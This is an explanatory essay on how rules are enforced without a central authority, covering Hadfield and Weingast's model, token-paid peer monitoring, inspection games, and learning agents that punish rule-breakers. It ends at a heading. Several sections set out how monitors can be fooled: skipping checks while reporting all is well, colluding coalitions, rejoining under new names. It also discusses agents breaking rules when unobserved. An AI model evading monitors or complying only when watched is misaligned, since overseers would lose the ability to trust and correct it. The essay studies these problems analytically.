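A factory that keeps no stock may have to stop its machines if a delivery comes two days late, while a buyer with a full warehouse would hardly notice. Hadfield and Weingast assume that each buyer has its own standard for when a seller has wronged it, and that nobody else can work out that standard with reasonable effort. A therefore cannot tell whether the seller has wronged B by B's standard, and the seller cannot avoid violating a standard it cannot predict. Announcing when they felt cheated would not help the buyers, because a threat deters the seller only if the seller can foresee what will trigger it.

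The buyers need a classification institution, a recognised source that tells everyone which acts count as wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast's examples include English common law, village elders and the Archbishop of Hamburg. The institution needs no power to punish. But there must be only one, or one whose rulings override the others, because if A followed the elders and B the archbishop, each might boycott alone and deter nobody.

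Not every institution could do this job. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, by Hadfield and Weingast, starts from a buyer, here B, who is deciding whether a boycott is worthwhile. If the institution hears only A's complaints, it will never protect B, so B's match with the standard is zero and B stays out of the boycott. The institution's rulings must also be general, because only B knows what kinds of trouble its business may run into, and the institution cannot list them all in advance. Unlike a list of past verdicts, a principle such as "a delivery more than four days late is wrongful" lets B work out how the institution would treat a case that has not yet arisen.

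B also needs the standard to be stable, because it loses from the boycott now and benefits only slowly. At 0.75 per period, the protection has to last at least seven periods to make up for the 3.5. The standard also has to be public. B must know what violates it, and be confident that A and the seller know this too and expect B to know it.

Impersonal reasoning means that the same facts lead to the same verdict, whoever applies the standard. If the verdict depended on the judge's friendships or debts, B would have to predict those too. Finally, the process must be open to B's claims. In an unforeseen case, B may be the only one who knows why a late delivery did so much damage, so it needs a chance to present the evidence and argue from the standard.

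These features resemble the lists that legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller drew up to describe the rule of law. The buyers, however, do not care about fairness and want the features only because they make a boycott worthwhile. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast look for features that are sufficient for the equilibrium and call only some of them necessary. In their later review, they write that the equilibrium is possible only if the institution has such features. The mathematics does not support this stronger claim, because two buyers and a seller could ask the institution about every delivery, even if nobody understood its reasoning. The case for impersonal and open reasoning rests on plausible but informal arguments, outside the proof, that constant questions would be burdensome in larger groups.

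A companion paper, *Collective Punishment* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011), examines real settings that had law but no central body to enforce it, including medieval Iceland. Punishment there depended on the inhabitants, but a designated legal authority, the Law Speaker, could settle what the law required when it was unclear. Everyone who might take part in a punishment could therefore act on the same answer. This fits the model's account of coordination. It is weaker evidence for its account of motives, because Icelanders may have punished offenders out of anger or loyalty to kin, rather than to show that the law still suited them.

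### More buyers, and a seller that fights back

The signal is powerful in the model because it takes both buyers to deter the seller. If there is a third buyer, C, and the other numbers stay the same, each absent buyer costs the seller 4.05, so any two of the three can deter it. If A and B stay away, C can keep buying, which saves it 3.5, and still have an honest seller. C's refusal to join them may make A and B doubt its support, but this matters little to them if they can deter the seller without it. Each buyer is therefore tempted again to leave punishment to the others, and the temptation grows with the size of the group.

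A and B could respond by following an institution that ignores C's complaints. The model allows this because the standard has to serve only those whose boycott is needed. Hadfield and Weingast note that if A and B belonged to an elite and C were a peasant, the standard could condemn only wrongs against the elite. The standard would have to cover C if C's help were sometimes essential, for example if chance decided which two of the three could boycott next. Such an arrangement protects agents because they can punish the seller, so an agent that cannot hurt the seller gets no protection.

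The seller in the model also does not retaliate against the boycott. In the example, B gains 6.75 and loses 3.5 by joining, a net gain of 3.25. If the seller could make each boycotter lose more than that, by spreading rumours about it or damaging its property, both buyers would do better to keep buying.

The seller might find it simpler to bribe B. Suppose the seller has cheated A and now offers B the good for 6 instead of 10. B can expect 13.5 − 6 = 7.5 from the purchase, which is more than the 6.75 the protection is worth, so it accepts. The seller still covers its costs of 5.5. If A treats B's purchase as the end of the arrangement, the seller can go back to cheating both of them. The model excludes such offers by assuming a fixed price, which would be hard to defend for AI agents that can renegotiate in milliseconds.

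### Could a state do the same?

The blog post *The rule of law and game theory* (2014) objects to the whole approach with two examples from traffic law. Drivers keep to the correct side of the road almost regardless of what the police do, because driving on the side that nobody else is using is dangerous. Many drivers gain by speeding, however, and cameras and penalty points change their incentives without any help from other drivers. The post calls it bizarre to assume that only decentralised enforcement can give a legal order a stable basis.

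The first half of this objection does not apply. Like the speeding driver, the seller would gain by breaking the rule, and only a penalty stops it. The institution coordinates the punishers. The point about the cameras is sound, however, and Hadfield and Weingast do not really deny it. They accept that official enforcement may make a legal order more stable, but add that it may also undermine that order. They doubt that the rule of law can survive if a state with a monopoly on force enforces it alone, without the support of ordinary citizens.

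The example shows why they might be right. An authority that could fine the seller 6 for every breach would deter it without any boycott. The authority would not need B's help, so it could do this whether the standard condemned half of the acts that B resents or none of them. It could therefore enforce a bad rule as easily as a good one, though it would not necessarily choose a bad rule, and compliance would not necessarily be less stable. Central enforcement can give agents a reason to comply, but it removes one of the pressures that make the rule a good one.

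### A newcomer in the orchard

An AI agent that joins an existing group has to find out which institution the others follow before it can use that institution's rulings. Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents built on a language model can do this in *Normative Modules*, a paper that Hadfield co-wrote. In their simulated farming community, Skymeadow, members can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. One or more chieftains serve as classification institutions, each announcing at the start of every round which fruit everyone should pick. The established members follow fixed programs and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit by their own standard, which may or may not be a chieftain's. The newcomer runs on a language model, and its only instruction on arrival is to be a good citizen.

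In one version, the newcomer also has a normative module. Before the newcomer acts, the module estimates whether the community would criticise a given choice and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose views match the community's criticism. Suppose, for illustration, that every chieftain starts with a weight of 1 and loses half of it each time it wrongly predicts the community's criticism. After three rounds, a chieftain whom the community ignores would have a weight of one eighth, while one whom it obeys would still have a weight of 1. The newcomer then avoids what the chieftain with the most weight condemns.

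Sarkar and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, a single chieftain called for apples, but the established members picked another fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. The newcomer with the module often picked apples by mistake when there was only one established member, but almost stopped doing so when there were five. A newcomer without the module kept picking many apples, although nobody else did and the others criticised it. In the second experiment, the community obeyed one of several chieftains. The newcomer with the module followed that chieftain at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting, while the one without it often failed to settle on the right fruit, especially in small communities.

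The evidence is modest, since each setting was run three times and behaviour settled within four to eight rounds. An agent that merely copied its neighbours would also have done well in both experiments, as long as the chieftains did not change their minds. Separating copying from respect for an institution would require the obeyed chieftain to switch to a new fruit before anyone else had picked it.

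The larger gap concerns motives. Sarkar and colleagues told the agents that the community does better if all pick the same fruit, but did not build this into the payoffs, so no agent gained by breaking the rule. The established members criticised offenders because they were programmed to, and Sarkar and colleagues say they did not explore the incentives to sanction. The experiments therefore cover the part of the two-buyer model in which everyone needs the same standard, but not the part in which B gives up 3.5 to uphold it.

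### Agents that help to enforce

Sarkar and colleagues call the wider goal normative competence. A competent agent can recognise a group's norms and institutions, and has the ability and the incentive to comply and to take part in sanctions. By 2026 this idea had grown into a research agenda for AI agents that run businesses or choose suppliers with little supervision. Its supporters argue that no developer can write down in advance everything a community will accept, so an agent must be able to find this out when it acts.

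Part of the agenda is to build institutions that software can consult. An issuer could certify an agent's conduct and revoke the certificate after a breach. Reputation records could show how an agent has treated earlier partners. Panels of citizens or experts could publish standards and answer agents' questions about doubtful cases, directly or through a model that predicts the panel's verdict. For instance, a purchasing agent might ask whether it should still buy from a supplier after a lower court finds that the supplier evaded taxes.

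The agent would also be expected to act on the answer by refusing to deal with a supplier that ignores the law. The reasoning is that many suppliers now obey the law partly because human customers would otherwise leave them. If AI agents replaced those customers and looked only at price and quality, that pressure would fade.

It is less clear why a self-interested agent would turn down a cheap supplier. In the two-buyer model, the arrangement ends if B refuses to boycott, but one purchasing agent among millions can keep buying without anyone losing faith in the law. The agenda therefore relies on a further norm that agents should punish violators, and on others refusing to deal with any agent that doesn't. Hadfield and Weingast kept this chain, in which agents are punished for failing to punish, out of their original model. It may work if records of who traded with whom are public and easy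 to check, which is more realistic for software agents than it was for medieval merchants.

A competent agent, which predicts punishment well, can also tell when a breach will go unpunished. The agenda therefore adds a second requirement, normative compliance, which means following the community's standard even when a violation would probably go unpunished. One proposed measure is the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond those expected in equilibrium, whether or not anyone punishes them. But a purely self-interested agent has no reason to comply when nobody is watching, so developers would have to train it to do so.

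## Paying agents to watch each other

An agent that would break a rule when unobserved might still keep it if it is usually watched. Yan, Nardin and colleagues argue in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) that central enforcement becomes impractical in large, highly distributed systems. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that pays agents in tokens to watch each other.

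Alechina and colleagues use the example of a website where agents post content. The rule forbids things like abusive comments and copyrighted images, which could expose the site to fines or lawsuits. In each round, a randomly chosen agent submits a post, and another agent may check it before it appears. If the checker finds a violation, the site discards the post. They assume that a checker never misses a violation and can immediately prove that it found one.

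Fines on violators could pay for the checking, but because agents can enter and leave the system freely, one that owes a fine can leave and come back under a new name. A fine therefore can't cost an agent more than its old name is worth, however large the fine is.

### What each role costs and earns

In the model, an author gains 1 unit of utility when its post appears, and a monitor loses α units for each check, where α is less than 1. Tokens have no value in themselves, but an agent without one cannot post. In the table, *b* is the probability that a post breaks the rule and *k* is a threshold that the agents use.

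| Role | Who fills it | Cost | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | Any agent, at random | 1 token | 1 unit if the post appears |
| Monitor | A random volunteer with fewer than *k* tokens | α units | 1/*b* tokens if it finds a violation |
| Receiver of the posting fee | A random agent with fewer than *k* + 1/*b* tokens | None | 1 token |
| Payer of the monitor's reward | A random agent with at least 1/*b* tokens | 1/*b* tokens | None |

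If one post in five breaks the rule, the reward for finding one that does is 5 tokens, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post.

A randomly chosen agent pays the reward, regardless of who broke the rule, so the payment is not a sanction. Payments between agents keep the total number of tokens constant. If the site itself collected the fees and paid the rewards, chance could leave too many tokens in the system or too few. With too many, nobody needs to earn more by monitoring, and with too few, agents cannot afford to post. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, explain why the violator does not pay. If violators paid, an agent would need 6 tokens before it could post, one for the fee and five for a possible reward. If violations are accidents that happen to everyone equally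 often, each agent pays the same on average either way.

Newcomers start with no tokens. If they started with a few, an agent could spend them on posts, never monitor, and return under another name for a fresh supply. Computer scientists call this a sybil attack. Starting with none prevents it, but also means that an honest newcomer can't post until it earns a token by monitoring or receives somebody's posting fee.

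### When violations are accidents

In the simpler version of the model, agents break the rule unknowingly and gain nothing from it. This version therefore covers only whether anyone has a reason to check for violations, and leaves out whether agents have a reason to comply.

An agent with few tokens may be unable to pay when it gets a chance to post. If checking a post lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 units and earns it, on average, a token that will later buy a post worth 1 unit, a patient agent volunteers before it runs out of tokens. A sole volunteer could wait until its last token, but one competing with hundreds of others has to start sooner. Alechina and colleagues prove that if the agents are numerous and patient enough, there is a token threshold *k* for volunteering from which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. When the agents follow this threshold, a monitor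 checks every post and no violation reaches the site.

All the agents have the same reason to monitor, but that reason is the pay and has nothing to do with the rule. They would also check for spelling mistakes if the pay were the same. They might even prefer no monitoring. With a violation rate of 0.2 and a checking cost of 0.1, the agents together get 0.7 units per round with monitoring and 1 without it, since no posts are then discarded and nobody spends effort on checks.

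There is also an equilibrium in which no agent monitors. To avoid it, the site can announce the monitoring strategy and ask agents to follow it, or threaten to shut down. If we count the site's losses as well, monitoring is worthwhile in this example when each violation does more than 1.5 units of harm. If the agents run the site together and bear that harm themselves, they also have a reason to want the rule.

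### When violations are deliberate

Now suppose that agents choose whether to break the rule, and that a forbidden post is worth 2 units to its author if it appears and nothing if a monitor catches it. Monitors still earn tokens only by finding violations. Alechina and colleagues prove by contradiction that no equilibrium has perfect enforcement:

1. Suppose that monitors catch every forbidden post.
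2. A forbidden post then brings its author 0 and a permitted one brings 1, so nobody submits a forbidden post.
3. Monitors find nothing and earn nothing, but each check still costs them effort, so nobody checks.
4. A forbidden post now brings 2 instead of 1, so agents submit them and nobody catches them, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Blockchain designers call this circular problem the verifier's dilemma. *opML* (2024), for instance, finds it in a scheme where validators check the results of machine-learning computations.

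A small game shows where the circle leads. It is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. One agent decides whether to break a rule and another whether to watch, and neither knows the other's choice. Breaking the rule gains 10, and getting caught costs 40. Watching costs 1, and catching a violation earns 5. The payoffs are as follows, with the first agent's payoff first:

| | Watch | Do not watch |
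|---|---|---|
| **Break the rule** | −30, 4 | 10, 0 |
| **Comply** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In every cell, one of the two agents would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is one where both choose at random. If the first agent breaks the rule with probability *v*, watching earns the second 5*v* − 1 on average, which is zero when *v* is 0.2. If the second watches with probability *w*, breaking the rule earns the first 10 − 40*w* on average, which is zero when *w* is 0.25. The first agent therefore breaks the rule 20 per cent of the time, and the second watches 25 per cent of the time. If violations were more common, the second agent would always watch, and the first would then do better to keep the rule. If they were rarer, the second would never watch. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the general result that the only equilibrium of a simple inspection game always includes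 some violations and some inspections.

In this equilibrium, the first agent breaks the rule unseen on 15 per cent of all occasions. It complies four times in five, but it has no reason to in the sense used here, because breaking the rule would give it the same expected payoff.

The violation rate depends on the watcher's payoffs, so harsher punishment would not reduce it. If the penalty were raised to 80, the second agent would watch only 12.5 per cent of the time and the first would still violate 20 per cent of the time. A reward of 10 would halve the violations, and a reward of 100 would bring them down to 1 per cent. But a reward that large would also tempt two partners to stage a violation, because one would lose 30, the other would gain 99, and they could share the net gain of 69. The token system picks both the monitor and the payer at random, so a group that stages violations is as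 likely to pay the reward as to collect it.

Alechina and colleagues' scheme can make deliberate violations as rare as the designer likes, though it does not eliminate them. After an agent submits a post, the site randomly decides whether to have it checked. If it checks half of the posts, a forbidden post brings the agent 2 units half the time, so it is worth 1 on average, the same as a permitted one. The designer picks a tolerable violation rate, say 2 per cent, and sets the reward for finding a violation at 50 tokens, so that a check still earns one token on average.

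The site keeps the violation rate near 2 per cent by adjusting how often it checks. If violations rise to 4 per cent, it checks 75 per cent of posts, and a forbidden post is worth only 0.5. If they fall to 1 per cent, the formula calls for no checks. Alechina and colleagues admit that this is perverse, because the site is designed to keep agents breaking the rule 2 per cent of the time so that its monitors earn enough.

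Lower tolerated rates are possible in theory but awkward in practice because they require larger rewards. A rate of 0.1 per cent requires a reward of 1,000 tokens. In a group of 1,000 agents with an average of two tokens each, at most two agents could have that much at once. The designer would have to issue many more tokens or collect the reward in small amounts from many agents.

Agents can also form coalitions whose members don't report each other. In a coalition of ten among 1,000 agents, a violator has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being monitored by a partner. Alechina and colleagues raise the checking rate slightly to compensate, and for larger coalitions they have several monitors check the same post. An agent that wants to wreck the system is harder to deal with. The agents keep a public record of everyone's tokens, and in the basic version the system stops if they disagree about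 the record, so one dishonest agent can halt the system. Standard methods for reaching agreement despite dishonest members would help, but Alechina and colleagues have not formally proved that the whole system withstands malicious agents.

### What the simulations tested

The proofs apply to very large groups, so Alechina and colleagues simulated groups of up to 25,000 agents to see whether smaller ones behave as predicted. There were two tokens per agent, agents volunteered when they had fewer than five, and one post in five broke the rule by accident. They measured how much the share of agents with each number of tokens differed from the predicted share.

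Over a million rounds, the distance stayed below 0.005 with 1,000 or more agents. A distance of 0.005 is roughly what would result from moving 0.35 per cent of the agents from one token count to another. With 100 agents, the distance was up to ten times larger. Even when every agent started with either no tokens or nine, the system came close to the prediction within five rounds per agent.

They also tried taking one token from each of five agents instead of five tokens from one. After 100 million rounds, the system had settled into a clearly different pattern, at a distance of 0.152. More agents were out of tokens, but none had sudden large losses.

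The simulations are good evidence that tokens keep circulating, but they don't test motives, because the agents followed a fixed threshold and did not choose whether to monitor or to break the rule.

### Paying watchers when there is nothing to find

The impossibility proof depends on monitors earning nothing when they find nothing. If monitors were instead paid for every check, one could take the fee, skip the check and report that all is well. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves a related limit for blockchains. If verifiers can report only "success" or "fail", no scheme has an equilibrium in which the prover and the verifiers are all honest without randomising. Paying for every check therefore requires evidence that a monitor that skipped the check could not make up.

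In a method called peer prediction, monitors who examine the same thing are paid according to how their reports compare. *It Takes Two* (2024) applies this to blockchain verifiers who may be too lazy to check. But if honest monitors always report that all is well, a lazy one can match them without checking.

*Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) avoids this difficulty by assuming that honest agents sometimes make mistakes. A committee of monitors votes on each post. A monitor pays a token if it disagrees with the majority, earns tokens from the post's author if it joins a majority in calling the post unacceptable, and earns nothing if it joins a majority in accepting it. If the committee is accurate enough, the model has an equilibrium in which no agent breaks the rule deliberately. Accidental violations still occur, so the monitors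 still have violations to find.

A committee of monitors is accurate but expensive. If each monitor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a committee of ten lets a bad post through less than 0.05 per cent of the time. But at 0.1 units per check, the committee costs 1 unit, which is the whole value of a post. Starting with five monitors and adding five more only when the vote is close cuts the average to about 5.4 monitors per post, or 0.54 units.

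In other equilibria, all the monitors approve everything without looking. Alechina and colleagues expect honest monitoring to prevail because most agents in such a community want the rule enforced. That is plausible for Wikipedia editors, but purely self-interested agents would need another reason to monitor honestly. A monitor that has lost many tokens can also escape its debts by rejoining under a new name, although this should be rare.

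A designer could also plant test violations. Rahman (2012) shows in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* that a contract can make a monitor responsible for its monitoring even when watching takes effort and only the monitor knows what it saw. Planted violations are one way to do this, because whoever planted them knows what an honest monitor should find.

In the small game, suppose a watcher gets a fee of 1.2 for each check instead of the reward. Violations are planted in 3 per cent of its checks, and it loses 50 if it misses one. A watcher that looks earns 0.2 per check, while one that only pretends to look loses 0.3 on average. If the designer orders checks on 30 per cent of occasions, breaking the rule costs the first agent 2 on average, so it complies.

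Paying agents to watch each other requires testing them with planted violations that look real and do no harm if a watcher misses them. The agent that plants the violations must not warn its friends. Watchers must leave a deposit of 50, because otherwise one that failed a test could return under a new name without losing anything. Somebody must also fund the watchers' fees, since fines bring in nothing once the violations stop.

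Tests are unnecessary if the watcher can commit to a random schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that an inspector who can do this gets lawful behaviour for as long as it has inspections left. In the small game, a watcher committed to watching 30 per cent of the time would stop all violations but lose 0.3 per occasion on average. Each time it watched, it would lose 1 and catch nobody, so it must be unable to abandon the schedule secretly. A site that suffers from every violation might accept that loss, but an agent that watches only for the reward would not.

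## Learning agents, poisonous berries and pointless rules

The agents in Alechina and colleagues' model know from the start what each choice will bring them. Software agents often have to learn this by trial and error, and a reward for punishing violators has no effect on an agent that has not yet learned how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied this problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually does more of whatever brings it reward. Their agents learned to keep a useful rule faster when the researchers added a pointless one.

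### A berry that harms the eater later

Eight agents move around a small grid for 1,000 time steps and eat berries, which grow back so quickly that the agents don't have to compete for them. Each berry is worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, and from 100 steps after eating one, an agent earns only 1 point per berry. Each agent sees the coloured pixels around it and starts with no built-in concept of berries, rules or other agents.

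An agent that understood the poison would avoid it without any rule. The agents discount the future by 1 per cent per step, so a point that arrives 100 steps later is worth about 0.37 points now. For an agent that eats a berry every ten steps, the poison takes away about 11 points at today's value, and the pink berry brings only 4. But the agent faces what is known as the credit assignment problem: by the time its rewards drop, it has eaten many other berries, and any of them could be the cause.

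A rule can help even if nobody understands the reason for it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the study, gives the example of Latin American groups that add ash to maize when they cook it. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents a potentially fatal disease called pellagra, but the cooks usually say only that it is their tradition.

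In the berry world, an agent that eats a forbidden berry is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it cannot. Any agent can punish a neighbour by firing a beam at it. The punisher loses 20 points and the target loses 35, but if the target is marked, the punisher collects the 35 points and the mark disappears.

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
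| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

An agent therefore gains points on average by firing only if the target is at least 57 per cent likely to carry a mark. Chasing a target also takes time. The 15-point reward is worth less than four berries, so an agent that could eat four berries during the chase does better to let the offender go.

### What the pointless rule added

Köster and colleagues compared three versions of this world. One had no rules, one had a taboo on the pink berry, and one had taboos on both the pink berry and a harmless teal berry. They call the teal berry taboo a "silly rule". They trained 15 separate populations of 12 agents in each version.

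| | No rules | Pink berry forbidden | Pink and teal forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time spent poisoned** | Does not fall | Falls quickly | Falls further |
| **Punishment of marked agents** | None, as nobody is marked | Rises, then falls | Rises higher, then falls lower |
| **Forbidden berries eaten** | None, as nothing is forbidden | Fewer at first, more later | More at first, fewer later |
| **Total reward of the group** | Lowest after early training | Higher | Highest in mid-training |

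The total reward includes the points lost through punishment. When Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods, groups with the silly rule earned significantly more than groups with only the useful one in the fourth, fifth and sixth. If the silly rule made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the fourth period would arise by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons. After a correction for testing ten periods, the results for the fourth and fifth remain significant, but the result for the sixth does not. The advantage in total reward later disappeared, although the groups with the silly rule continued to avoid the poison better. One possible reason is the points lost in enforcing the extra rule. Each correct punishment reduces the group's reward by 20 points, about as much as a poisoned agent loses on seven berries.

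The proposed explanation depends on the order in which the agents learn. They first stop firing at unmarked agents, then get better at hitting marked ones, and only after that eat fewer forbidden berries. Two taboos lead to more violations early on, so the agents get more practice in punishing. Chasing a marked agent takes the same skill whatever it ate, whereas agents have to learn to avoid each kind of forbidden berry separately. Once punishment is quick and reliable, an agent loses 35 points soon after eating a pink berry, which is much easier to learn from than a loss that begins 100 steps later.

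Differences between populations support this account. Among populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (correlation −0.79). Among populations with both rules, the correlation was −0.39, which could be chance in a sample of 15.

Köster and colleagues also took agents out of training at various stages and put each one alone in a room with a single object. Agents from groups with the silly rule attacked a marked figure sooner and were more reluctant to eat a pink berry. This shows that the agents themselves had learned something different and were not just reacting to different neighbours, but it does not prove that practice was the cause.

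Fewer mistakes probably contributed too. In the 2020 version, some populations with only the useful rule went back to firing at unmarked agents, which lost the group 55 points each time, while populations with both rules did not. The benefit tended to be larger with more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, but the pattern was irregular. When the number of agents varied from six to ten, the benefit peaked at eight, the number in the main experiment.

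If practice is the explanation, the extra rule would only burden a group that already punishes well. Agents built on language models might therefore benefit less, because those models were trained on a great deal of text about rules and punishment. But pointless rules could still help skilled agents by giving them information. In an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, which Köster and colleagues describe, an agent that often sees others enforce trivial rules can be more confident that they would also enforce an important one. This helps it decide whether to stay in the group.

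### Where the reason to punish came from

The agents in the berry world have a common motive to keep the taboos, since each loses 35 points if another agent catches it breaking one. A forbidden berry is worth 4 points, so an agent that eats one loses on average if the chance of punishment exceeds about 11 per cent. The risk of punishment is the only reason to avoid the teal berry. The agents also have a motive to enforce the taboos, because a correct punishment earns 15 points. This avoids the second-order problem of getting agents to punish, since the reward comes from the offender's loss, much as medieval Icelanders could take an outlaw's property.

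This arrangement depends on the marks. If punishers could collect 35 points from any target, marked or not, every agent would gain 15 by firing at whoever was nearest. In the experiment, the researchers' program assigns the marks, so no agent can forge one or bribe its way out of one. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the rule and the reward for enforcing it. Their study therefore helps explain how agents learn to respond to an incentive, but does not explain how a group of self-interested agents would come to have that incentive.

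The useful rule is also an easy case. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, object that the berry world contains no conflict between individual and group interests. An agent that eats a pink berry harms only itself, so it would avoid the berry even without the taboo if it understood the poison. A quota on computing time is harder to sustain, because an agent that fully understands the quota still gains by breaking it.

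### Punishing a partner or a stranger

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested punishment in a setting that does have this conflict. Five learning agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and after each round they may punish someone. Depending on the population, an agent can punish its own partner (direct punishment), a player from a game it wasn't in (third-party punishment), or both. The punisher loses 10 points and the target loses 3.

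An agent gives up 10 points to punish a defector. In one version it gets 7 back, a net loss of 3, and in another it gets 12, a net gain of 2. When punishing brought a net loss, the agents did not learn to punish in any of the set-ups, and cooperation failed. This happened even in populations where agents could choose their partners by reputation. Punishing defectors improves an agent's public reputation, so a punisher in those populations might have made up its loss by being a more popular partner. When punishing brought a net gain, cooperation emerged in all of the set-ups.

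This is stronger evidence about motives than the berry study provides, because it shows what happened when the reward for enforcing was too small. The experimenters also had to supply most of the punisher's 12-point reward, since a defector loses only 3 points when another agent punishes it.

With the larger reward, third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment but less total reward. Populations that used both kinds cooperated soonest and most, but had the lowest total reward because they had twice as many chances to punish cooperators by mistake.

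The agents' learning histories may explain why. Under direct punishment, the agents at first punished cooperators and defectors alike, and defection stayed common for about 350 of the 2,000 episodes. With many defectors to practise on, they eventually stopped punishing cooperators. Under third-party punishment, cooperation spread early. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the agents then saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish, so some went on punishing cooperators. If so, a group that cooperates early can end up with poorly trained enforcers, a problem the silly rule may have reduced in the berry world.

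The difference in results may be partly due to the information the agents had. Agents that used third-party punishment could see reputations when they decided whether to cooperate, while those that used only direct punishment could not, because Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each type the information with which it cooperated best. Groups of five are also small, although they cite another study in which third-party punishment supported cooperation among as many as 128 learning agents.

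### Learning which acts the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn what their group punishes without being told which acts are wrong. Each agent sees a public record of who punished whom, and in what circumstances, and uses it to train a classifier, a small network that predicts whether the group would punish the agent in view. The learning agent then receives an extra reward for punishing someone the classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing anyone else.

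In one of their two games, agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best with a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each would rather leave it to the others. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and turns grey when it eats, so agents that only eat are easy to spot.

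Groups with the classifier and the extra reward usually settled on one colour more clearly than ordinary learning agents did, and earned more even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The total number of punishments stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The benefit must therefore have come from a change in whom they punished and when, rather than from punishing less.

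Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents plant blue early on and punish those who do not, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, which reinforces the pattern. A simple calculation shows why such a rule can last. It assumes that a berry's growth rate is proportional to its colour's share of the patches, and it ignores any reward lost by planting and punishing. If an all-blue field gives each agent 1 unit of reward, an even mixture of the three colours gives it only about 0.44. An all-red field gives 2 units to agents that like red and 1 to the rest. Every agent therefore has a reason to want the blue rule rather than an even mixture, even though a red rule would be better for half of them and no worse for the others. But an agent that switches to red on its own risks punishment and does little to change the mix of colours.

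Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze the classifiers after an early stage of training, because when the classifiers kept learning, the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. The cause is uncertain, but it may be that once a forbidden act disappears, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops predicting that the group would punish it. A frozen classifier avoids this problem but can't adapt if the group changes what it punishes. Agents did best with access to a public record of every case, but those that learned only from punishments they had observed themselves still did better than ordinary learners.

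The agents in these experiments develop the rule themselves and obey it out of self-interest, to avoid punishment. But they punish others partly because the researchers reward them for agreeing with the group. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, by contrast, a buyer joins the boycott to protect its own later purchases. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents do not need such a benefit to punish, so they are not purely self-interested.

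### Inferring a rule from those who keep it

An agent can also learn a rule without seeing any punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that assume the others share a set of rules and mostly follow them. If another agent passes up something it wants, the learner treats this as evidence of a rule against taking it. The learner starts with a list of 68 possible rules and updates the probability of each after every action it observes.

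Suppose a learner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a rule against taking apples from another agent's land. It then sees a hungry agent walk past such an apple. It considers this behaviour 90 per cent likely if the rule exists and 30 per cent likely if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of the rule triple from 1:9 to 1:3, so its probability rises to 25 per cent. After the fourth such observation, it is 90 per cent.

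In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules about apples, land and cleaning a river. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas trial-and-error methods need millions. It was unsure about the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed.

By the end, the learner had found 83 per cent of the real rules on average, but about two thirds of the rules it had adopted did not exist. For instance, it sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. It had never seen anyone move then because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. A group of three learners that started without any rules converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose.

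When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan repeatedly replaced old agents with newcomers, a ban on eating too many apples lasted even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties that applied to a single role, such as cleaning the river, did not last reliably even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because newcomers had fewer agents to learn them from.

These experiments have no sanctions. The agents comply because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave them an internal penalty for breaking any rule they believe in. The researchers deliberately leave the question of motive open, and say of machines that "we can often design them to want to comply with norms". That may be true of a developer's own agents, but it does not help with agents someone else designed to pursue only their own gain. Without the internal penalty, an agent could use the same method to work out that its neighbours will leave its apples alone,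 and then take theirs.

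## Language-model agents sharing a fishery or an energy reserve

Agents built on language models already know what a rule is, because their training text is full of quotas, fines and quarrels over shared land. A researcher can describe a fishery to them in a paragraph and see within a few simulated months whether they overfish. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) did this with a simulation called GovSim, which later researchers have adapted. Agents in GovSim cannot fine or expel each other, so one that holds back must either expect to gain by it or have acquired some inclination to restraint in training.

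### A month at the lake

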